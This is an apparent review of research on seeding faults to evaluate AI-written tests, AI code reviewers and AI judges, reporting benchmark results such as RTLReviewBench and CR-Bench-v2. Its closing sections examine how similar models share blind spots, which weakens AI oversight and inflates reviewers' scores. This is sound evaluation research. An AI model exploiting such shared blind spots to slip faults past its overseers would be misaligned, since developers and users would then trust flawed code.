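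Chang and colleagues tested AdverTest on 200 real bugs from Defects4J, so their study is more informative than MutGen's about whether the faults are useful. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles, AdverTest's tests caught 66.6% of the bugs, compared with 61.4% for HITS, the best competing AI tool, and 44.4% for EvoSuite. The abstract gives the gain over HITS as 8.56%, but that is relative; the difference is about five percentage points. Both AdverTest and HITS did worse with GPT-OSS-120B, but AdverTest's lead was larger, at 57.1% to 33.9%. The significance test combined the results for both models, so it doesn't show whether the five-point lead with DeepSeek could be due to chance.

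The most useful experiment for judging whether AI-written faults are better than rule-based ones is a smaller one on 50 of the bugs. Chang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to write the tests throughout and varied its input.

| What guided the test-writer | Real bugs caught, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with a single round of tests | 13 |
| Lines that no test had reached | 17 |
| The news that some mutants had survived, without details | 20 |
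| Surviving rule-based mutants from Major | 23 |
| Surviving AI-written mutants | 27 |

Both kinds of mutant guided the test-writer better than coverage did. The AI-written mutants led to four more bugs than Major's rule-based ones, but that difference is too small to rely on. Even if they led to every bug that Major's did and four more, chance alone would produce a gap this lopsided 12.5% of the time, according to the standard test for paired results. The result fits the idea that AI-written faults are better guides, but most of the benefit comes from showing the test-writer surviving mutants of any kind.

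The experiments also gave AdverTest an advantage, because both agents worked on the corrected version of each program. The researchers then checked whether the finished tests failed on the faulty version. In one example, from the charting library JFreeChart, developers had fixed a bug by adding a call to a function that returns the larger of two numbers. AdverTest's fault-writer changed that call to return the smaller number, or removed it, which recreated something close to the original bug. The test-writer then wrote a test that caught it. A programmer whose code still had the bug would have no such call for the fault-writer to alter.

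Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that for most bugs no mutant alters code that the fix introduced. Every tool in the comparison started from the corrected programs, so the ranking is fair. But the percentages measure how well the tests would catch an old bug if it came back, not how many bugs AdverTest would find in code that nobody has fixed yet.

### Tests that lock in a bug

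ACH, MutGen and AdverTest all treat the program they are given as correct. If it has a bug, a generated test may pass because of that bug and then fail when someone fixes it. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call such tests fault-enforcing and measure how often they occur.

The researchers took 145 past changes to three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They generated 60,780 mutants by applying fixed rules to the code around each change, and kept only those that the project's own tests missed. To remove equivalent mutants, they also discarded any that a language model, given both versions of the code, could not kill with a test within eight attempts. Each remaining mutant represented a faulty change that a project's maintainers had accepted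 without noticing the fault.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as a programmer's assistant. It received the code before the change, the faulty code after the change and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It had to write a test that ran the changed lines, with up to six turns to get the test to pass. The researchers ran the final test on both the faulty and correct versions.

| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
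|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code (enforces the fault) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code (reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the fault outnumbered tests that revealed it by 3.5 to 6.5 times. In practice the balance would be worse, because existing tools throw away any test that fails on the code they receive, which removes every test in the second and fourth rows. Among the tests these tools would keep, 21% enforced the fault in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas, and none revealed it.

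In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for whether the user had supplied an optimizer. This made an ordinary call crash, and the generated test passed only if it crashed. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests likewise passed only if the code raised an error. A reader who knew what the function was for might well notice such a test, but it looks like any other test in a coverage report.

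Charoosaei and colleagues also followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its enforcing test through the later history of each project, reinserting the fault at every step. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still passed with the fault and failed without it. Most of the others were lost because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The developers' own tests exposed the fault at some point for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit. Because the researchers kept putting the fault back, the experiment can't show how long real bugs would have lasted. It does show that an enforcing test usually keeps working as the code around it changes, so a developer who eventually finds and fixes the bug will probably make the test fail.

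These rates may not carry over to other settings. The faults came from fixed rules, and the researchers found that many of the faults the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. They tried only one test-writing model, a fairly small one. Results also varied a lot between changes, with a 95% interval of 8% to 26% around SciPy's 16.9%. The experiment imitates a programmer who accepts generated tests without reading them, whereas Meta's engineers review each test from ACH and rejected about a quarter. Nobody has measured whether such reviews catch fault-enforcing tests. The engineers' stated reasons for accepting tests, such as extra coverage and unusual inputs, apply equally to a test that demands the wrong answer.

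Charoosaei and colleagues recommend taking the expected result from a specification or the programmer's description of the change, instead of from the code. They also recommend reporting a failing test as a possible bug before repairing or deleting it. This would give programmers many failures to check. Across the three projects, 5,389 generated tests failed on the faulty code, but only 626 (12%) had found the fault. The share would be even smaller in practice, because every change in the experiment was faulty and most real changes are not. Meta's catching system has the same problem, which is why it needs filters and why people chose the 41 cases it reported.

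## Scoring AI reviewers on seeded and real faults

Unlike a failing test, an AI reviewer's flag doesn't prove that the code is wrong. The reviewer may flag correct code, or flag faulty code for a reason unrelated to the fault, so counting the mutants it flags isn't enough to score it.

### A procedure for reviewers that read

1. Pair each faulty item with a correct one that meets the same specification. Otherwise a reviewer could score well by flagging whatever is long or complicated.
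2. Show the reviewer one item at a time. In ordinary work it has no correct version to compare with.
3. Record the detection rate on the faulty items and the false-alarm rate on the correct ones, and keep the two separate.
4. Check that the reason given for each flag names the actual fault. For the blocked-user fault, "blocked strangers can read public posts" is a detection. "The function doesn't handle missing values" isn't, even though the verdict is right.
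5. Report an interval for each rate.

Suppose a reviewer flags 45 of 50 faulty programs (90%) and 11 of 50 correct ones (22%). If its true detection rate were only 78%, it would still flag 45 or more of the faulty programs about one time in 40. If the true rate were 97%, it would flag 45 or fewer about one time in 40. The exact 95% interval for its detection rate therefore runs from about 78% to 97%. This interval accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that seeded faults are easier to find than real ones.

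The false-alarm rate matters more than it seems, because most code a reviewer reads is correct. If 1 change in 20 is faulty, a reviewer that reads 1,000 changes will see 950 correct ones and could raise a false alarm on any of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 faulty changes | 45 | 5 |
| 950 correct changes | 209 | 741 |

Only 45 of the 254 flagged changes (about 18%) are faulty, compared with 45 of 56 (80%) in the test set, where half the programs were faulty. The absence of a flag is more informative, since only 5 of the 746 unflagged changes (0.7%) are faulty. The 22% false-alarm rate is uncertain, with an interval from about 12% to 36%. Even if the detection rate is exactly 90%, the share of flagged changes that are faulty could therefore be from about 12% to 29%.

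### Twelve models on 114 pairs of hardware modules

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) followed this procedure closely. It contains 114 pairs of short hardware modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The two modules in each pair share a specification, but one passes a simulated test and the other fails it. In 97 pairs, the faulty module is a Qwen2.5-Coder model's failed attempt to write the circuit, so the fault is real, meaning that nobody intended it. Engineers planted the other 17 faults by hand.

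Twelve models reviewed the modules one at a time without running them. For each one, they answered "correct" or "buggy", or abstained, and gave a short reason. The last column of the table applies the 1-in-20 assumption to Mahmud's results.

| Model | Detection rate | Detected for the right reason | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged items faulty, if 1 in 20 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 97.4% | 96.5% | 1.8% | 74% |
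| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 1.8% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 99.1% | 5.3% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 97.4% | 13.2% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 96.5% | 11.4% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 93.9% | 14.9% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 97.4% | 94.7% | 15.8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 92.1% | 28.9% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 93.9% | 38.6% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.4% | 90.4% | 53.5% | 9% |
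| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 90.4% | 58.8% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 41.2% | 9% |

Together, the models rejected correct modules in 325 of 1,368 judgements and missed faulty ones in 59 of 1,368. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for 30 of the misses. The other eleven models have nearly the same detection rate, so GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would be hard to tell apart by detection alone, even though one would raise about eleven times as many false alarms as the other in use.

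Even 114 correct modules are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate well. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2 of them, which gives a 95% interval of 0.2% to 6.2% for its false-alarm rate. If 1 module in 20 is faulty, the share of its flags that are correct could be anywhere from 45% to 96%.

Mahmud read the rejections and found three recurring causes. Models misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those for how many bits a calculation keeps. They invented timing or reset requirements that weren't in the specification, and they objected to legal constructs from newer versions of the language.

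The answer format also affected the scores. By default, the models had to write the verdict before the reason, and in 15 answers the reasoning that followed supported the opposite verdict. Mahmud then had them reason step by step before giving a verdict. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell from 59% to 19%, and its overall accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. But it also missed 10 faulty modules instead of 2, and GPT-4.1 mini's misses rose from 3 to 16. If 1 item in 20 were faulty, the change would raise the share of GPT-4.1's flags that are correct from 8% to about 20%, which may or may not be worth the extra missed faults.

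On the three models that gained most, putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points on its own. The instruction to trace the logic had no effect when the verdict still came first. A majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help either, because the five answers agreed on more than 90% of items, including many the model got wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

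The benchmark started with 120 pairs, but in six of them the "faulty" module turned out to be equivalent to the correct one. Three had failed the simulation because an explicit delay made the right output arrive too late for the test's clock. The other three differed from the correct modules only in how the simulator treats the moment before the circuit starts.

The twelve models accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 judgements, and the original scoring counted each acceptance as a miss. The other 114 pairs also produced 59 misses, so 5% of the pairs caused half of the apparent misses. Claude Haiku 5.5's detection rate was 91.7% with the six pairs and 96.5% without them.

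The bad labels also made most models seem to miss 30% to 50% of the faults from one code generator, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder. All of these apparent misses came from the three modules with delays. Nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's other faults.

A module labeled correct can also be faulty. All twelve models rejected one such module, and Mahmud found that it contradicted its own specification in a case the simulated test didn't catch. The pair stayed in the benchmark, so at least 12 of the 325 false alarms are arguably correct reviews. Mahmud found the six equivalent modules by inspecting those whose output differed only slightly from the reference. Formally proving each pair equivalent or different would be a better check, but the study didn't do this.

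### Checking the reasons

Mahmud also audited the explanation for each of the 1,309 correct detections. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the specification, both modules and the simulation output, but not the reviewer's name. They labelled each explanation as identifying the real defect, describing a false one or being too vague to tell. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements.

The explanation identified the real defect in 1,234 cases (94%), contained a false claim in 50 and was vague in 23, with 2 left in dispute. In one module, the fault was a reset that didn't wait for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged the module but blamed a valid line of code elsewhere and never mentioned the reset.

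A reviewer that rejects most code will reject most faulty code even if it can't identify the faults. The audit shows how much this inflates a reviewer's score by counting only detections with correct explanations. Counted this way, Llama 3.3 70B's detection rate falls from 74% to 41%. GPT-4.1 rejected even more of the correct modules than Llama did, but it named the actual defect in 90% of the faulty ones.

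All three auditors were also among the twelve reviewers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 93% of the explanations, but nearly all the explanations were good, so two lenient auditors would agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.54. Both models rated explanations from their own company's models more favourably, by up to 9 points in Sonnet's case. A person then checked all 50 claims labelled false and confirmed that 48 were false. A manual check of 96 explanations labelled good found none that invented a defect.

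### Real faults and mutants on the same designs

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a rule-based mutant of the same correct module. Together, the twelve models missed the real fault in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Ten models missed more real faults than mutants, one missed the same number of each, and one missed one mutant and no real faults. Llama missed 9 real faults and 4 mutants, but the other eleven models together still missed more real faults (19) than mutants (5).

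Mahmud reports that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. That overstates the evidence, because the 504 judgements come from only 42 designs and several models can misjudge the same difficult design. No single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets after correction for the number of comparisons.

The reviewers detected 94.4% of real faults and 98.2% of mutants, so they missed real faults about three times as often. In code with 1,000 real faults, they would find about 944 and miss 56. Mills's formula, using the detection rate for mutants, would give an estimate of about 17 missed faults.

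One explanation Mahmud offers is that a mutant changes a single visible symbol, whereas a model's own mistake sits in code that the model wrote to look right. The miss rate also depends on the rule used to make the mutant. In the full set of 50 mutants, 6 of the 10 misses came from swapping the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The models missed 5% of the mutants made that way, which is close to the miss rate on real faults. They missed none of the mutants made by swapping "and" with "or", so a benchmark built only from that rule would have given every reviewer a perfect score.

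Fixed rules made all the mutants, so these results don't cover seeded faults written by a language model. The real faults in the comparison were all accidental mistakes by Qwen2.5-Coder, so the result may not apply to mistakes that people make. It does suggest that rule-based faults are too easy to stand in for the mistakes of AI programmers. The modules are also short, from 6 to 134 lines, and most of the correct versions come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training.

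*Tricky²* (2026) offers material for part of the missing comparison. It starts from a collection of faulty programs that people wrote for programming tasks and has a language model add exactly one new bug to a program while keeping the human one. *Tricky²* acknowledges that models' accidental faults would be more realistic but considers them infeasible to collect at scale, because researchers seldom know which code a model wrote. Mahmud's benchmark suggests that, for small tasks that come with tests, researchers could collect such faults by having a model attempt the tasks and keeping its failures.

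### An F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic faults and 0.066 on real ones

A much larger gap appears in Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, which compares five models as code reviewers. The study scores them by F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a listed fault, and recall is the share of the listed faults that it finds. Then

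F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A reviewer with a precision of 50% and a recall of 10% has an F1 of 0.17, whereas the average of the two is 0.30.

Kumar and colleagues tested five AI reviewers on 100 synthetic faults and 50 real bug-fix pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The best reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the synthetic faults and 0.066 on the pull requests. The other four reviewers' scores fell by 94% to 99%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that synthetic benchmarks can overstate a reviewer's ability by as much as 12 times.

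The synthetic faults came from 13 fixed rules applied to 8 code templates, so again no language model wrote them. They included familiar mistakes such as removing a check for missing values, shifting a boundary by one and writing a password into the code. Each synthetic change contained a single fault, and the median length was 5 lines. The real changes had a median length of 117 lines, often across several files, with reformatting and tidying mixed in.

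Size could therefore explain much of the gap, but the data can't separate size from realism. No synthetic change was longer than 40 lines, and the published counts imply that only 2 of the 50 real ones were under 50 lines. Haiku's F1 was 0.070 on real changes of 50 to 150 lines and 0.043 on those above 150. Its score was already near zero on the moderately long changes, which suggests that something besides length lowered the scores.

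One likely cause is the way the real faults were listed. A program labelled them, with no checking by hand, by treating each piece of code that the fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. Haiku's counts imply roughly 335 listed faults across the 150 samples, and if each synthetic sample has one, the 50 real pull requests have nearly five each. A fix usually addresses one bug, so many of the listed faults are probably renamed variables or other edits made alongside it. A reviewer that found the one true bug in such a change would have a recall of about 20%. If it also reported a real bug that wasn't on the list, its precision would fall.

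The samples may have a more basic problem. They are the pull requests that fixed the bugs, and Kumar and colleagues don't mention reversing them. If the models saw the changes unreversed, they were reviewing bug fixes, and a model that found nothing wrong would have been right.

Kumar and colleagues also ran Haiku on a separate benchmark from the company Martian, with 50 other real pull requests and 136 faults that people had selected. Its F1 there was 0.364, more than five times its score on their own real changes but still far below its 0.847 on the synthetic sample. Some gap between synthetic and real samples therefore probably remains. But the pull requests, projects and judge were all different, and the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of realism from that of size.

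The study also reports that adding a second model's findings to Haiku's lowered recall from 0.293 to at most 0.226, which suggests problems with the scoring. Keeping every finding from both models can't reduce the number of faults found, so the two figures must come from different ways of matching findings to faults.

### Known defects in real pull requests

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, avoided the problem of direction by looking for the change that had introduced each bug. They started from 500 bug reports and fixes for open-source Python projects that people had already checked. They traced the lines each fix altered back to the pull request that had last changed them. They kept the 174 bugs for which the trace led to a single pull request and a language model judged that careful review could have prevented the bug.

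They tested four models, each in two ways. In the first, the model reviewed the change once. In the second, it then criticised its own review and looked for what it had missed. The best results came from the second way, with GPT-5-mini detecting 33.7% of the 174 defects and GPT-5.2 detecting 33.0%. With that many defects, chance could account for a range of roughly 26% to 40% around either figure. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial review tool, detected 8.1%.

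Each pull request has one known defect but may contain others, so Pereira and colleagues didn't automatically count comments about other issues as mistakes. Three language models sorted the comments into those that identified the known defect, other valid suggestions and noise. By this count, 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, though it rarely found the defect that later needed fixing. A team would therefore rate the tool much higher if it judged whether the comments seemed sensible than if it tested the tool on known faults.

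The three AI judges agreed on which systems were better but not on how well each one did. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority of three developers on 72% of 60 comments. The developers agreed with each other only between 48% and 75% of the time, so their majority isn't a firm standard. The trace can also be wrong, because the last change to a line isn't always the one that broke it. A reviewer would then lose credit for missing a bug that the change it reviewed hadn't introduced.

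Nearly all the faults in both studies are real, so seeding explains little of the difference between 33% here and more than 96% for most models in Mahmud's study. Mahmud's reviewers had a complete specification, a short module and a direct question about whether it was correct, while Pereira and colleagues' reviewers had a change to a large project, a brief description and no list of requirements. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the task, and a reviewer's score on a seeded benchmark of short functions can't predict how it will do on pull requests, however realistic the seeded faults are.

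Companies can test AI reviewers on their own past bugs. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, used confirmed security flaws from Airbnb's code. In one test, they gave the reviewer the pull request that had introduced a flaw, after one of the researchers had confirmed by hand that it was the source. In the other, they gave it the whole repository as it stood just before the fix.

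| Model | Found in 40 pull requests (95% interval) | Found in 49 repositories (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (38% to 67%) | 61.2% (47% to 74%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20% to 48%) | 71.4% (58% to 82%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (9% to 32%) | 36.7% (25% to 51%) |

The intervals are wide because the test used only 40 faults. GPT-5.5 scores highest on pull requests and Sonnet on repositories, but neither has a statistically significant lead over the second-place model. Of the seven comparisons the researchers tested, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on pull requests remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

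This study doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, which is hard to do with a collection of past bugs. When Sonnet missed the known flaw in a repository, it still reported five other problems on average. In one case, it reported missing permission checks on five related parts of the same service, and these problems may well have been real. Nobody had confirmed or ruled out the additional problems, so the researchers counted them neither for nor against the model. GPT-5.5 judged whether each finding, including its own, matched the known flaw, and the researchers haven't checked its verdicts against people's at scale.

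To get more test cases, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest deliberately writing insecure pull requests, by hand or with AI help, and never merging them. Each fault's location would then be known for certain without tracing it through the project's history. These faults could be as easy to spot as Mahmud's mutants, but they could be compared with the 40 confirmed faults.

### Errors planted in answers and scientific papers

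*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to text, testing models that grade other models' answers. GPT-4-turbo wrote answers to 500 questions and instructions, then inserted 22 kinds of error into them, such as a wrong date, an arithmetic mistake or an ignored instruction. An error counted as detected if the grader scored the altered answer lower than the original.

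People checked every planted error and found some of the faults that Meta's engineers would later find in mutants, including cases where GPT-4-turbo had described an error correctly but hadn't put it into the answer. The final set had 1,884 answers with real losses of quality and 516 with changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as a paraphrase. Like correct programs, the harmless changes test whether a grader raises false alarms, in this case by marking down answers that are no worse.

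On average, the five graders missed more than half of the planted errors, though they did better when they had a reference answer. Sometimes a grader pointed out the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score, so the measured detection rate depends on whether scores or explanations are counted. The graders are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *FLAWS*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 alter passages in papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. After filtering out trivial edits, they had 713 altered papers. Five models then searched for the error and ranked the passages most likely to contain it. GPT 5 did best, placing the error in its top three passages for 19.2% of papers and in its top ten for 39.1%. Someone who checked GPT 5's top ten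 passages in every paper would read about 26 passages for each planted error found.

Planting errors in recent, peer-reviewed papers makes it less likely that a model saw the original in training, and less likely that the paper already contains a serious error, which a reviewer could find and get no credit for. Xi and colleagues chose planted errors because real ones are hard to label. Authors who withdraw a paper often don't say exactly what was wrong, and critics on public comment sites may have misread it. Xi and colleagues cite one earlier project in which people located 91 errors in 83 withdrawn or criticised papers.

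With 713 papers, the 95% interval around GPT 5's 39.1% detection rate is about 36% to 43%, far narrower than Airbnb's intervals. But that rate is for errors that two language models wrote and a filter kept because they were hard to spot. Xi and colleagues didn't run the same reviewers on authors' own mistakes, so the detection rate on those could lie well outside that range. Testing the reviewers on a few dozen well-documented real errors would estimate the rate a journal editor needs to know, though with a much wider interval.

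## When similar models write the faults and look for them

A fault-writer can only seed faults that it can come up with. If the assessor is a similar model, it may be worst at finding the faults that the fault-writer left out, and its score will then be too high.

### What a shared blind spot does to the score

Suppose that 70% of the real faults in a company's code are of kinds that one family of models produces when it writes faults. A reviewer from the same family finds 90% of these faults but only 30% of the rest.

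| Real faults | Number | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds the family thinks of | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Other kinds | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 280 |

The reviewer finds 72% of the real faults. But all the seeded faults are of the kinds in the first row, and it finds 90% of those. Using Mills's formula, the company would divide 720 by 0.9, conclude that there were 800 real faults, and estimate that the reviewer had missed 80 of them, when it had actually missed 280.

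In general,

excess in the score = share of real faults of other kinds × difference between the two detection rates = 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.18.

The score is too high only if the fault-writer leaves out some kinds of fault and the reviewer is worse at finding those kinds. If the reviewer finds 90% of the seeded faults and would find 90% of the omitted kinds too, the omission doesn't change the score. Seeding more faults from the same writer doesn't correct a score that is too high, because it only narrows the confidence interval around 90%.

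The ranking of reviewers can also be wrong. A reviewer from another family that finds 75% of both seeded and real faults would look 15 points worse than the same-family reviewer on the seeded faults, even though it finds slightly more of the real ones (75% against 72%).

### Writing a fault and noticing one

Faults that a model doesn't think of writing may not be hard for it to notice, although the example assumes they are. A fault-writer starts from correct code and knows what it changed, while a reviewer has to work out what the code should do and find where it doesn't. A model might never think of letting blocked strangers read public posts, but still spot the mistake when it compares the code with the rule.

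A model can also write faults that it then fails to catch. Chang and colleagues used the same model to write both the mutants and the tests in AdverTest, and they report that 36.2% of the mutants that compiled survived. Equivalent mutants explain little of this, since the researchers put their share at 3.45%. But the model aimed some of its mutants at lines where the tests had already failed to catch faults, so a set of mutants that wasn't targeted this way would probably have had fewer survivors.

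The assumption is most plausible for a model's own misconceptions. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a library function rounds halves up. It may write code that relies on this belief, and it will probably accept similar code in review. It is unlikely to plant this fault on purpose, because it doesn't regard the code as faulty. The seeded faults would then leave out the mistakes that a similar reviewer is most likely to share.

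### Selection can push the score down

The score can also be too low if someone selects faults because they were missed, as happens with faults written to slip past tests. Suppose reviewer A finds 900 of a company's 1,000 seeded faults, and the company keeps only the 100 that A missed. If A misses 90 of them again on a second reading, its score falls from 90% to 10%. Reviewer B finds 75% of the original 1,000, and its misses are unrelated to A's, so it still scores about 75% on those 100. A model similar to A would probably score somewhere in between, so the selection lowers scores across A's whole family.

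Mahmud built a hard set of hardware modules this way, from the 22 pairs on which at least six of the twelve reviewers had made a mistake. The reviewers averaged 67% accuracy on these pairs and 86% on the full benchmark. Mahmud recommends the hard set for testing future models but warns that it gives a biased estimate for the twelve models whose mistakes were used to select it. Future models that resemble those twelve may also be at a disadvantage.

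### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For every pair of models on two public leaderboards, they looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
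|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

After the researchers controlled for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more in their mistakes, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more than sharing a company on Helm, where an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

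Comparing the models with random guessing makes their agreement look more remarkable than it is. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting, so two students who had never met would probably also choose the same one more than a third of the time when both were wrong. The measure also only covers questions that both models got wrong, whereas a company testing reviewers needs to know how often they miss the same fault.

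Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. The basic form of their similarity score is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

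If the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also compares which answers the models choose and the probability they give each one.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves. They asked 39 models 8,707 questions in multiple-choice and open form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges marked the open answers right or wrong without an answer key.

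All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for the marked model's accuracy, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

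A judge that accepts a wrong answer is like a reviewer that misses a fault. But these wrong answers were accidental, so the study is better evidence about reviewing a similar model's ordinary work than about finding faults that model planted. The study is also correlational, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities.

In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't cover current models.

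### Panels of judges

More recent studies measure how often judges go wrong on the same items, which is closer to missing the same fault. They convert the average correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. About half of the mistakes on those items were answers of "contradiction", so the judges were often wrong in the same direction.

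In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, the effective number would stay below five no matter how many more judges with that correlation were added.

Choosing judges from different model families does not reliably reduce correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that error correlations were 0.19 higher within families than between them on UltraFeedback, as the researchers had predicted, but 0.078 lower on RewardBench. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

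Some errors that judges appear to share may be errors in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake, as happened with the hardware module that all twelve of Mahmud's reviewers rejected. Kumar and colleagues report a shared blind spot in 19 of 150 samples, where none of their five code reviewers found a listed fault, but their list of faults was unreliable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between general language models and specialised judging models. Its data could not separate shared training from other causes, such as unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human raters.

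### Why a different company may not mean different training

Companies rarely publish their full training data, but they can all draw on the same public web, including code repositories, textbooks and programming forums. A company may also train its model on text written by another company's model, which can pass on that model's mistakes. Two models from different companies may therefore have learned the same misconception from the same source.

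In one striking case, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the models. Such close agreement suggests a common origin, but it's impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the models share data, a base model or something else.

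### Tests that catch models' bugs better than people's

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied test suites that language models had helped write for programming-contest problems. These suites missed bugs in people's programs much more often than bugs in models' programs. The models' errors also clustered tightly, while people's were more varied. Ma and colleagues call this a "homogenization trap", in which the tests focus on the kinds of mistake models make.

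The pattern fits the blind-spot calculation if people's bugs are treated as the other kinds of bug. But people's bugs may simply be harder for any test suite to catch. Checking that would require running tests written by people on both sets of bugs. The models' bugs were also accidental rather than seeded.

### Studies that cross writers with reviewers

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect for seeded faults. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean (ten each of Python code, tutorials and scripts for talks) and planted five errors in each item. A fresh Opus session and models from other companies then reviewed the items without seeing the original request.

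| Reviewer | Planted errors found | F1, all items | F1, code | F1, tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27.1% | 28.6% | 40.7% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.0% | 23.4% | 38.1% |

Opus missed nearly three quarters of the errors it had planted, so being able to write a fault doesn't guarantee being able to find it. It scored highest on code and lowest on tutorials, but Song didn't test those differences for significance. The overall differences in F1 between Opus and the other two were not significant.

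The reviewers' misses did overlap. In the first run, Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the errors and both missed 65, compared with about 24 and 54 if their detections had been unrelated. This needn't reflect shared training, since some errors are probably just harder for everyone.

A program matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. In the first run, 20 of Opus's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some errors that Opus found. The raw outputs of the Opus reviews no longer exist. Even with perfect records, researchers would need faults written by another model to tell whether GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer in general or Opus is unusually bad at finding its own faults.

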